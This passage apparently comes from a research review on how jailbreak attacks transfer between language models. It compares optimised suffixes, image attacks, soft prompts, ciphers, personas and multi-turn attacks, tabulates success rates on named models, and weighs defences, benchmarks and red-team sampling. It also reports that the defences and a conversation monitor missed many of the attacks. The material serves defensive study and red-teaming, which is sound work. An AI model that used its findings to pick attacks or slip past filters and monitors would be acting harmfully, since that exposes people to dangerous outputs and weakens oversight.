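| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

In the last column, the attacker had up to four tries per request. The attacker also had an advantage with Google's PaLM 2, because the researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful.

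Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this might be why the Vicuna suffixes worked so well on GPT models. That would fit the distillation experiment by Angell et al., in which training one model on another's answers improved transfer to the other model. But the Vicuna suffixes worked almost as often on PaLM 2, which had no such connection to Vicuna, although the eight tries probably account for some of the success rate on PaLM 2.

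Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall. Zou and colleagues saw the fall as a sign that the string was overfitting to quirks of the source models. Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) give a similar explanation in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*. They found that optimised strings draw the source model's attention away from the harmful words in a request, but not the target model's.

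A suffix can also fail because the target model fails to interpret the prompt. When Zou and colleagues joined three suffixes, the success rate rose to 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but fell to 24.2% on GPT-4, which more often responded with a request for clarification.

### Models on which suffixes failed

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy repeated the search on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco, making three suffixes for each combination. They then tested the suffixes on 13 open-weight models and measured how much each one increased the share of harmful answers to 25 requests. Some suffixes worked on Guanaco 7B, Koala 7B and MPT 7B. The average increase was close to zero on six models whose developers had used preference optimisation for safety (versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling).

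The two studies used different requests and scoring methods, so Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the original experiment using its methods. They got similar results for four models and found no transfer to Llama 2 7B, for which the 2023 paper gave no result. They concluded that the results differed mainly because the studies tested different target models. However, they had optimised the suffixes on three of the four models with similar results, so only the fourth, MPT, was a test of transfer.

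Some of the failures are also weak evidence about transfer, because the suffixes hardly worked on the model they were optimised on. The suffixes optimised on Llama 2 13B failed on other models, but they also increased harmful answers from Llama 2 13B itself by an average of only four percentage points.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by using a search method that produces fluent text instead of meaningless strings. Prompts found on Vicuna 7B succeeded 47% of the time on Vicuna itself, 97% of the time on Guanaco 7B and never on Llama 2 7B, according to a keyword check. Whether these readable prompts transferred therefore depended on the target model.

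The shared-representation explanation doesn't easily account for this result, because this version of Vicuna and the chat version of Llama 2 7B come from the same base model. The two probably represent ordinary text in similar ways, although Meade and colleagues didn't measure this. They differ mainly in post-training, and the Llama 2 chat model's developers trained it much more thoroughly to refuse.

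Meade and colleagues also ran a distillation experiment, in which they trained the Llama 2 7B base model on the chat version's answers to ordinary conversations. The student refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the models with preference optimisation, but it did not acquire its teacher's resistance to attack. After 100 steps of the search, suffixes had raised the student's rate of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points and had not raised the teacher's.

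Preference optimisation may not explain the difference in vulnerability. When the researchers used it to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the model was about as vulnerable as one fine-tuned on the same data. They suggest that the amount of safety data and model size may also matter.

### Three measures inside the model

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* examines which suffixes work on requests other than the one they were made for. The researchers generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model, on four models. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Most of the study is about transfer between requests on one model, but it includes a smaller test of transfer between two models.

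The researchers used three measures based on the refusal direction, r. Let a be the model's activation at the end of the plain request and b its activation after they add the suffix. If r has length 1, the measures are:

refusal connectivity = a · r

suffix push = a · r − b · r

orthogonal shift = length of the part of (b − a) at right angles to r

Refusal connectivity is how strongly the plain request activates the refusal direction. Suffix push is how far the suffix reduces that activation, and orthogonal shift is how much the suffix changes the model's activations perpendicular to the refusal direction. For example, if the refusal direction r is (1, 0), the plain request's activation a is (4, 1) and the activation with the suffix b is (1, 5), then the refusal connectivity is 4, the suffix push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

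The researchers used all three measures in a regression that estimates the chance that a suffix works on a new request. The coefficients show the effect of increasing each measure by one standard deviation while the others are at their average. A coefficient of 1.06, for example, means that the odds of success are about 2.9 times as high:

| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
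|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna 13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |

Suffixes that shifted activations further away from the refusal direction were more likely to work on every model. Suffixes generally succeeded less often on requests that activated refusal strongly. Shifts orthogonal to the refusal direction had a smaller effect, which sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the chance of success.

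The researchers also found that a suffix made for one request works better on requests with similar meanings, but similarity of meaning explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model. This shows that a suffix's success depends little on the subject of the request, so the suffix probably acts on something more general, such as refusal. The result isn't evidence against the explanation that Angell et al. propose, because that explanation concerns how similarly two models represent the same prompts, and this test compared the meanings of different requests.

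The strong result for suffix push is less informative than it seems. A successful jailbreak prevents refusal, so we would expect the refusal signal to be weaker when an attack is about to succeed. The researchers ran two experiments to test whether the measures could be used to change the outcome.

In one, they had a model reword each request ten times and checked whether versions that activated refusal less were easier to attack. They were, but only slightly, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. In the other, they changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push or orthogonal shift:

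| What the search favoured | Success with the ordinary search | Success with the best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Larger push | 1.38% | 2.14% |
| Larger orthogonal shift | 1.45% | 2.65% |

These are relative gains of 55% and 83%, but success remained rare. The researchers tried six settings for each measure and the table shows only the best, which exaggerates the benefit. Favouring either measure too strongly made the suffixes worse than those from the ordinary search. The 83% gain is also based on only 53 successes, compared with 29 for the ordinary search.

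When tested across models, suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama 3.2. This resembles the pattern in the agent competitions, where attacks that worked on resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too. The three measures had much the same effects from Llama 3.2 to Qwen as within Qwen. There were too few successes in the other direction to find any significant effect.

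This suggests that a meaningless string might transfer because both models have a signal that drives refusal and the string weakens it in each. That would require some similarity in how text affects refusal in the two models, but they wouldn't have to give the string the same meaning. One pair of small models is limited evidence for this. A stronger test would use many pairs and check whether the suffixes that most weaken the refusal signal in one model also do so in the other.

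### Images that worked only on their source

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. Many consist of a vision model, a language model and a connector that converts the vision model's output into vectors the language model can use. An attacker with access to the weights can adjust an image's pixels until the model answers harmful requests.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer, using more than 40 open-weight models. Every image optimised on a single model worked on that model but had almost no effect on any other, even one that shared its vision model or language model. The researchers then made images that worked on eight models at once, and these also failed on every model outside the group.

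Images transferred only when the source and target were nearly identical. In one experiment, researchers trained four versions of a model from the same vision model, language model and untrained connector, using overlapping data. An image optimised on one version scored about 87.5% for harmful and useful answers on that version. On the other three, it raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.

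Further training of a single model also weakened the attack. An image optimised against a model after one pass through the training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, not much above the roughly 30% scored without an attack. Images didn't transfer at all to a version whose connector had an extra stage of training by itself, even though both versions started from identical parts. Schaeffer and colleagues took this as a sign that the connector plays a critical role.

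Image attacks could still work on a model the attacker had no access to if the attacker had enough close relatives of it. Images optimised on eight near-identical models worked almost as well as possible on most of the others in the group, though not on the version with the extra training stage. Similarity clearly matters for these attacks, but the models had to be much more alike than Llama and Qwen are.

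Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image attacks may fail to transfer because there are so many possible images. There are about 10^1,900,000 possible 512-by-512 colour images, compared with about 10^104 possible 20-token suffixes for a model with a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens. A search over that many images can easily find one that exploits quirks of one model, or of eight models at once, without finding a weakness that other models share. That would explain why attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one.

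The researchers stress that they don't claim transferable image attacks are impossible. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports optimised images that transfer, and attributes earlier failures to overfitting. How well image attacks transfer may therefore depend partly on the method used to optimise the images.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

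*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations, and this distinction may also explain why suffixes transfer better than images. Each model has its own internal coordinates, so a change that has a large effect in one model's coordinates may have none in another's.

The proof starts with a network that converts an input x into a representation φ(x), then multiplies it by a list of weights, w, to get its output:

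f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network uses the same representation in different coordinates. An invertible matrix, Q, describes the change, and the second network adjusts its weights to compensate:

f₂(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any attack on the input affects them equally. If an attacker instead adds the same change, δ, directly to each network's representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which are usually different.

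For example, suppose network A represents an input as (2, 1) and outputs the first number, while network B represents it as (1, 2) and outputs the second. Both output 2. If an attacker changes the input so that A's representation becomes (5, 1), B's becomes (1, 5), and both output 5. But if the attacker instead adds (3, 0) directly to each representation, A's becomes (5, 1) and it outputs 5, while B's becomes (4, 2) and it still outputs 2.

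The attack is very unlikely to transfer by luck in a large network. If Q is a random rotation or reflection and the representation contains H numbers, the effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√H. It is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one. For 4,096 numbers, the standard deviation is about 1.6%, and the chance that the effect is at least a tenth of its original size, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

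The researchers acknowledge that real models differ in more complicated ways than this, so they ran experiments on image classifiers, language models and vision-language models. On the language models, they used soft prompts, which are lists of vectors that replace tokens. An attacker needs access to the model to insert them, because they can't be typed as text.

| Models | What the attack changed | Did it transfer? |
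|---|---|---|
| Ten image classifiers, identical except for random seed | Pixels | Yes, with similar or slightly lower success |
| The same classifiers | Activations at an internal layer | Rarely, and mostly at the first layer tested |
| Eight language models, compared in groups from different developers | Soft prompts | Almost never |
| 13 versions of one Llama model from different stages of fine-tuning | Soft prompts | Consistently, often as well as on the source |
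| 16 vision-language models | Text suffixes | From 0% to 100%, depending on the target |
| Vision-language models | Image representations after the connector | Yes |

The fine-tuned versions of Llama had almost the same internal coordinates. Given the same text, two of them produced activations with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. This supports the idea that attacks on representations can transfer if the coordinates match. However, the soft prompts varied greatly in strength between searches, which the researchers say limits their conclusions about language models.

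The results for images fit the theory less well. The researchers count pixels as an input in the experiment on classifiers, but treat optimised images as attacks on the representations of vision-language models. They argue that text is the real input to these models and that an image acts more like a disturbance to their activations. This is plausible when a connector inserts image features into a language model, but it is also a convenient way to classify attacks already known not to transfer. The last row of the table is better evidence. The attacks transferred when the researchers bypassed the connector and optimised the features it would have produced, so differences between connectors may stop ordinary image attacks from transferring.

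The matching coordinates in this theory are also different from the representational similarity that Angell et al. measured. Swapping the two numbers in every representation, as in the example, doesn't change the distances between representations. Each input would therefore have the same neighbours in networks A and B, giving a similarity of 1, yet the attack on A's representation had no effect on B. So a high score for shared neighbours doesn't imply that attacks on representations will transfer.

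### What this means for ciphers

This distinction may help explain why soft prompts fail on other models, but it doesn't explain why ciphers fail on them, since ciphers, like personas, are attacks on the input.

Overfitting from too much freedom in the search can't easily explain it either, because ROT13 gives only one way to write each request.

The proof guarantees that attacks on the input transfer perfectly only between networks that give the same output for every input. Two real models might respond to plain English in much the same way but differ completely on base64 because only one can read it, as was roughly the case with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in tests by Wei and colleagues. The proof alone therefore can't explain why ciphers fail to transfer, and the most obvious candidate is a difference in the models' ability to decode them.

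Differences in safety training can also keep attacks from transferring. They probably explain why suffixes and fluent attacks from Vicuna failed on Llama 2, since the harmful request remained in plain English that Llama 2 could read. The same training could stop a cipher attack on a model that decodes the request.

Researchers could use suffixes to help separate these two causes. They could measure how well personas, ciphers and suffixes transfer among a large set of models, then repeat the comparison with only the models that can read the ciphers. If decoding is the main obstacle, ciphers should transfer much better in the smaller set, and suffixes should transfer about as well as before. If all three kinds of attack transfer better, the models in the smaller set probably have something else in common, such as similar safety training.

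## What should a red team test, given how attacks transfer?

Red teams often start with a library of attacks that worked on other models, because running old prompts takes much less work than writing new ones. If a prompt from the library gets harmful help from the target, the target has a weakness, whatever made the attack transfer. The team learns much less when a prompt fails. The prompt may have suited only the model it came from, or the developer may have trained the target to refuse that wording. In either case, an attacker might still succeed with a new prompt written for the target. In one competition, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model against live attackers but not against replayed attacks.

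### What 100 failures show

Suppose that each attack of a certain kind has a chance p of working on the target. The chance that 100 independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^100. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with 100 failures, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A team that sees no success in 100 trials can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such attacks work. For other large numbers of trials, this upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials.

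However, the trials have to be independent. If a team puts 100 requests into one persona template and the model has learned to refuse that template, all 100 will fail. Ten unrelated templates with ten requests each might give little more information than ten independent trials, for which the limit is 26%.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of attack in the sample. If the 100 trials consist of 90 personas and 10 ciphers, up to 3.3% of personas and 26% of ciphers could still work.

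Results from the research organisation FAR.AI show how much the choice of sample matters. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 jailbreak techniques, including personas, fictional documents and encodings. They combined these at random into 1,000 attack designs, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from the same techniques. They called a design universal if it got harmful help with more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks:

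| Model | Universal designs, of 1,000 random ones | Universal designs, of 500 by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

A team that tried only 100 random designs on Gemini 3.1 Pro would have had a 16% chance of finding no universal one. It could then have concluded, correctly, that fewer than 3% of random designs were universal. But almost half of the expert's designs were universal, even though the expert hadn't tuned them to Gemini.

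For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,000 failures mean that likely no more than about 0.3% of random designs are universal. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so roughly 300,000 universal designs could still exist. The automated judges also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that people had found in a sample. If they missed successes equally often for every design, one that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on only 69% and wouldn't count as universal. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

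### Why a single score can hide a weakness

Imagine a test suite with 90 persona prompts and 10 cipher prompts:

| Model | Personas that work | Ciphers that work | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 90 (10%) | 0 of 10 | 9% |
| B | 0 of 90 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9% |

The two models get the same score, but an attacker who knows about ciphers would almost always succeed against model B. If the suite contained equal numbers of each kind of prompt, A would score 5% and B 45%. The score depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model, so a new version of the suite with fewer ciphers can make the same model look safer.

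Real models can differ this sharply too. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, sent models the same harmful requests in different forms. In some tests, they split the text of a request across several images. In others, they also replaced words and used matching background colours as the key. These are some of their success rates:

| Model | Plain text | Split across images | Split across images with colour cipher |
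|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 37% | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was vulnerable to split images but not to the cipher, and the reverse was true of GPT-4o mini. An average over the two would describe neither model well. The scoring behind these rates favors the attacker, since an attack counted as a success if any of three runs scored above zero.

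### Dividing the work

A shared library of personas, stories and arguments is a good starting point for testing semantic attacks, because almost any chat model can interpret a persona prompt. A team can run the same library on each new model with little extra work.

With encoding attacks, the team first needs to know what the target can read. It can send harmless requests in each encoding, then harmful ones, and compare the responses:

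| Harmless requests in the encoding | Harmful requests in the encoding | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Refusals | The model reads the encoding and recognises the harm |
| Correct answers | Harmful answers | The model has a weakness |
| Nonsense | Nonsense | The model can't read the encoding, but a later version might |
| Refusals | Refusals | The model rejects the format, and may or may not recognise the harm |

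Checking first which encodings the target can read also saves effort. Testing 20 encodings with 100 harmful requests each takes 2,000 prompts. If the team first sends ten harmless requests in each encoding and finds that the target can read six of them, it needs 200 prompts for the reading test and 600 for the harmful requests, or 800 in total. The reading test should be lenient, because Handa and colleagues found that models sometimes answered requests they had only partly decoded. The team should also repeat the test for each new version of the model, and try the readable encodings together with the strongest personas, since expert attackers often combine the two.

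The evidence supports only part of this division. Semantic attacks can also be specific to a model, as the AIM persona was. In their August 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues tried 100 semantic prompts, mostly from public sources, on six open-weight models. They also ran 1,000 conversations per model in which they spread a harmful goal over four messages:

| Model | Success with single messages | Success over four messages |
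|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 75.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 56.1% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 59.9% |

Four of the models refused all 100 single-message attacks, but three of them were jailbroken in more than a fifth of the longer conversations. Both kinds of attack are semantic, so even a limit calculated for "semantic attacks" would have been misleading. The comparison isn't exact, because the longer conversations used different prompts and ran with a monitor switched on.

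Readable attacks don't always transfer better than unreadable ones. When Cai and colleagues moved prompts from large models to very small ones, optimised suffixes transferred up to 88% of the time. Prompts from AutoDAN, an automated method that produces more readable text, transferred at most 53% of the time and usually less than 20%.

A shared library is therefore only the first stage of testing for semantic attacks. If none of its attacks work, the team still needs people or automated attackers to adapt personas, stories and longer conversations to the target. For encoding attacks, the team has to start target-specific work earlier, by testing whether the model can read the encoding.

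### How existing test suites cover the two families

The industry association MLCommons publishes one of the broadest jailbreak benchmarks. According to MLCommons, its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* covered role-play, misdirection, encodings and attacks in other languages. The main measure is the resilience gap, which is how much the share of safe responses falls when the same system is attacked. A system that responds safely 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points. This measure separates the effect of the attacks from the system's ordinary failures, but models A and B above could have the same gap. Version 0.5 also withheld the systems' names, so customers couldn't use the results to choose between them.

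The next version addresses the problem of coverage. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, note that role-play and personas tend to dominate informal collections, while encodings may get too little attention. They propose sampling from four families of attack and reporting results by mechanism:

- Perturbation changes the wording or spelling but keeps the meaning.
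- Encoding abuse puts the request in another representation.
- Overt carriers include role-play and direct instructions to ignore the rules.
- Composition and ordering splits or rearranges parts of the prompt.

These families don't quite match the division between semantic and encoding attacks. Perturbation includes misspellings, paraphrases and optimised suffixes, which may transfer for different reasons. Like an overall score, a single score for perturbation could hide a weakness to one type of attack, so results for each subcategory would be more useful. The proposal also leaves out multi-turn conversations, which exposed the largest weaknesses that Pratap and colleagues found in their audit.

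Maple and colleagues published no scores for models. They said they hadn't yet checked how reliable the automated judges were for each kind of attack, so a high failure rate might reflect the judge rather than the model. This matters especially for ciphers, since a judge may not be able to decode a harmful answer.

### How quickly do fixed sets go stale?

Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because developers patch them, so they mostly rewrote the prompts and kept only the underlying technique. In the August 2026 audit, four models refused all 100 prompts, which suggests that some public collections can no longer distinguish between newer models. The four models may have been trained on the prompts or be better at refusing in general.

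Some prompts last longer, like the public jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor and also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A company's newer model can also resist jailbreaks better in one area without improving in others. Ten of the expert's designs were universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

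None of these results shows how long a test set typically stays useful. To measure this, researchers could test each new release with the same set of prompts and with newly written prompts that use the same techniques. If only the old prompts stop working, the developer has probably trained against their wording. If both stop working, the model has become more resistant to the technique.

Generating prompts automatically can slow this ageing. Timm and colleagues say that their method of combining techniques could produce millions of prompts, and they plan to update the leaderboard as companies release new models. Software can renew the wording and combinations, but people still have to add new techniques, because a model could learn to resist all 67 and remain vulnerable to one that isn't on the list.

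### Defences that alter or inspect the prompt

Developers can also use what they know about transfer to build defences. Many existing ones assume that an attack is a short, strange string attached to an ordinary request. Pratap and colleagues wrote down the assumption behind each of six defences and predicted what would happen if semantic attacks violated it. They then tested five of the defences on single messages:

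| Defence | What it does | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies and takes a majority vote | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and checks what remains | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the tokens in seven copies, has the model fill them in, and takes a vote | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewords the prompt in seven ways and takes a vote | 16.0% |
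| Perplexity filter | Looks for text that a language model finds surprising | 11.5% |

None of the defences helped much on average. Erase-and-Check gave the same result whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, as we would expect if the harmful meaning is spread through the text. Rewording a persona prompt preserves the persona, and the perplexity detector never flagged the prompts because they were fluent.

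The researchers also conclude that defences can make models less safe, but the evidence for this is weaker. The attack success rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM, but the researchers compared defended and undefended models 30 times, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. The rate on Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter, which only blocks prompts and so can't make a model comply more often. Results probably varied between runs, and the baseline used only one response per prompt. The drop on Granite from 56% to 28% with Self-Denoised Smoothing is harder to dismiss.

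The sixth defence monitored the longer conversations. It raised an alarm in 12% of those that ended in a jailbreak and 15% of the others. The researchers count the alarms in the second group as false, but those conversations seem to have been failed attacks, so an alarm may have been appropriate. The clearer problem is that the monitor missed 88% of the successful jailbreaks.

### Screening prompts with a small model

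In their May 2026 paper, Cai and colleagues used transfer as a warning sign. Before a prompt reaches the large model, a very small "draft" model writes 20 responses to it. A safety classifier, LlamaGuard 2, reads the prompt with each response, and the system blocks the prompt if the classifier flags more than 15% of the responses. Refusals by the draft model also count as a sign of harm.

The attack doesn't have to work reliably on the draft model to be detected. If the system flags each response with an independent probability of 30%, the chance of at least four flags in 20 responses is 89%. If the probability is 10%, the chance is 13%. Detection therefore depends heavily on how well the attack transfers to the draft model.

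The results follow this pattern. With its better draft model, the system missed 57% fewer optimised-suffix attacks than LlamaGuard 2 did on the prompt alone, but only 7.7% fewer attacks using AutoDAN's more readable prompts. It was also much faster than checking the large model's finished answer. On Llama 3 70B, the time to detect an AutoDAN attack fell from 101.6 seconds to under one second. The system allowed 98% of harmless prompts, the same as LlamaGuard 2 on the prompt alone.

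Ciphers could be a serious weakness. A draft model with 125 million parameters probably can't read most of them, so it would write harmless nonsense while the large model decoded the request. The researchers tested no encoding attacks. They also argue that differences in vocabulary make it difficult for attackers to find prompts that work on the large model but not on the draft model. They don't report testing this.

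### Translating the request into a familiar form

Broomfield and colleagues propose a defence that fits encoding attacks better. They argue that if a model responds safely to a request in one form, it should respond safely to every form with the same meaning, including translations, ciphers, images and versions split over several messages. They call failure to do this the structural safety generalisation problem. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful text attacks worked only when split over several messages, and 8.3% worked only as a single message.

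Their defence has the model rewrite each input as a plain English instruction. If the model refuses the rewritten version, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, the model answers the original. The researchers tested this on GPT-4o with the two kinds of image attack that had worked best against it:

| System | Attack success | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
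| With NeMo Guardrails, an existing safety system | 7% | 42% |
| With rewriting | 6% | 17% |

Rewriting avoids the main weakness of a small draft model, because the model that checks the request can read anything the answering model can. But the defence depends on the model refusing the plain version, and it adds processing to every request. The test covered only two kinds of attack on one model from 2024. It doesn't show whether rewriting would also remove a persona or a persuasive argument, where the extra context is part of the meaning.

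### The case for safeguards outside the model

Angell and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on refusals trained into a model. Their distillation experiment suggests that an attacker could collect a commercial model's answers to harmless questions, train a similar model on them, and develop attacks on that copy without sending the commercial model a suspicious request. They therefore recommend external classifiers, which developers can inspect and update without retraining the main model. A classifier also doesn't have to balance being helpful against being harmless, and it may be easier to recognise a harmful answer than to avoid writing one.

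The experiment supports the first part of this argument better than the second, because it didn't test any classifiers. Classifiers have weaknesses of their own, as Zhu and colleagues found with Anthropic's classifiers.

The audit by Pratap and colleagues shows that several ways of altering or inspecting the prompt fail against semantic attacks, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because it excluded classifiers that check the model's answers. Such classifiers could still work, since the answer may contain recognisably harmful instructions even when a persona hides the purpose of the request.

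Timm and colleagues recommend separate checks on the prompt, the model's reasoning and its answer. Suppose the model complies with 10% of attacks and a classifier misses 10% of harmful exchanges. If the failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get through both. If the same ciphers defeat both, up to 10% could get through, in which case the classifier adds nothing. A red team with enough access should therefore test the model and the classifier separately as well as together, and record which family of attack gets past each one.

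## Can the weaknesses of an unseen model be predicted?

When a company releases a new model, researchers may already have results for hundreds of attacks on dozens of older models. If those results predicted the new model's weaknesses, a red team could start with the attacks most likely to work. The task is to predict which attacks or attack families will succeed before trying any of them on the new model.

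A forecaster can predict how the attacks will rank, how often each will succeed, or whether any will succeed at all. Each prediction needs different evidence, and a forecast can be right about one and wrong about another. If a forecast gives four attacks success rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and the true rates are 8%, 6%, 4% and 2%, the ranking is perfect but the predicted rates are ten times too high. At the true rates, an attacker who tries each attack 25 times still has a more than 99% chance of at least one success, if the tries are independent. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published attack success rates mix such quantities, because some count a success whenever at least one variant of an attack works.

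### What a forecaster needs to know

The possible predictors differ in how much access they require:

| Predictor | What the forecaster needs | Does it distinguish between attacks on one model? |
|---|---|---|
| Similar representations | Activations from both models | Only with attack results from similar models |
| Similar answers | The new model's answers to a set of prompts | Only with attack results from similar models |
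| Shared lineage | The model's developer or base model | Only with attack results from related models |
| General capability | Benchmark scores | Not by itself |
| Decoding ability | Answers to harmless requests in each encoding | Yes, for encodings |
| Strength on a source model | Results for the same prompts on another model | Yes |

Testing whether a model can decode a cipher can rule out an attack that uses it, but can't show that the attack will work, because a model that decodes the request may still refuse.

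Strength on a source model, by contrast, ranks individual prompts but gives the same ranking for every new model. Similarity between models could help show which source model to rely on.

Angell and colleagues studied both predictors, but they described a pattern among 20 models after attacking all of them. They also measured similarity at the layer four-fifths of the way through each model because that layer predicted transfer best. A forecaster would have to choose the layer before seeing any results for the new model.

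### A fair test and a simple baseline

In a fair test, researchers hide every attack result for some models and see how well a method predicts them. Hiding only scattered results would make the task easier, because the remaining results for a model would reveal how weak it is. Researchers should also hide whole model families, because predicting one version of Llama from another tells us little about how well the method would work on a new developer's first model. To test forecasts about new kinds of attack, they would have to hide whole attack families as well.

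The method then has to beat a simple baseline:

predicted success = average success of the attack family + weakness of the model

Here, a model's weakness is how far the average success rate of attacks against it is above or below that for other models. The forecaster can estimate it from a few test attacks or, if there are none, assume that the new model is typical.

Results from Nguyen and colleagues show how this works. Suppose we know how six attacks did on Llama 2 and Vicuna, and want to predict how they will do on Qwen3. Each figure is the share of 50 requests on which the attack succeeded, according to the judge that applied the StrongREJECT criteria:

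| Attack | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Average of the two | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 2% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 30% | 32% | 31% | 50% |
| ICA (examples of compliance) | 0% | 44% | 22% | 2% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 22% | 100% | 61% | 36% |
| PAIR (rewording) | 8% | 34% | 21% | 20% |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 18% | 34% | 26% | 28% |

If we predict the average for each attack, the mean error on Qwen3 is 11.8 percentage points. Qwen3 is about five points less vulnerable overall than the other two models, but correcting for this hardly changes the error, even though the correction uses Qwen3's actual results.

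Using Llama 2's results to predict Qwen3's gives an error of 10 points, and using Vicuna's gives 25. Similarity between models would therefore help only if we could use it to tell in advance that Qwen3 would respond to these attacks more like Llama 2. Even then, the gain would be only 1.8 points, which could easily be chance, because a success rate of 25% measured on 50 requests has a standard error of about six points.

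The baseline already accounts for how strong each attack is and how vulnerable each model is overall. To improve on it, similarity has to predict which attacks work unusually well or badly on a particular model. If one model were 20 points more vulnerable than another to every attack, similarity would not improve the baseline's predictions.

Adding percentages can produce impossible predictions, such as a success rate of 110%. The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for analysing test results, avoids this by adding on a scale of log-odds:

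log(success rate / failure rate) = strength of the attack + weakness of the model

An attack with strength 1 on a model with weakness −2 has log-odds of −1, which is a success rate of 27%.

### Filling in tables of test scores

Researchers have made more progress with ordinary test scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, mostly of capability, which covered 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They found that two numbers per model were enough to predict most of the missing scores. They also predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using data that predated each release and five of the new model's own scores, with a median error of 4.8 points.

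An error of a few points may be little better than guessing the average if most models score close to it. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests prediction by holding out about a tenth of the models at a time from several such tables, including the BenchPress table from Zeng and Papailiopoulos. Given 15 scores for each held-out BenchPress model, the paper's method had a typical error of 0.91 standard deviations of a benchmark's scores, compared with 1.18 for a standard method, which did about as well as predicting each benchmark's average.

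Safety scores may be harder to reduce to a few numbers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks. One number per model explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. The three roughly corresponded to how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context.

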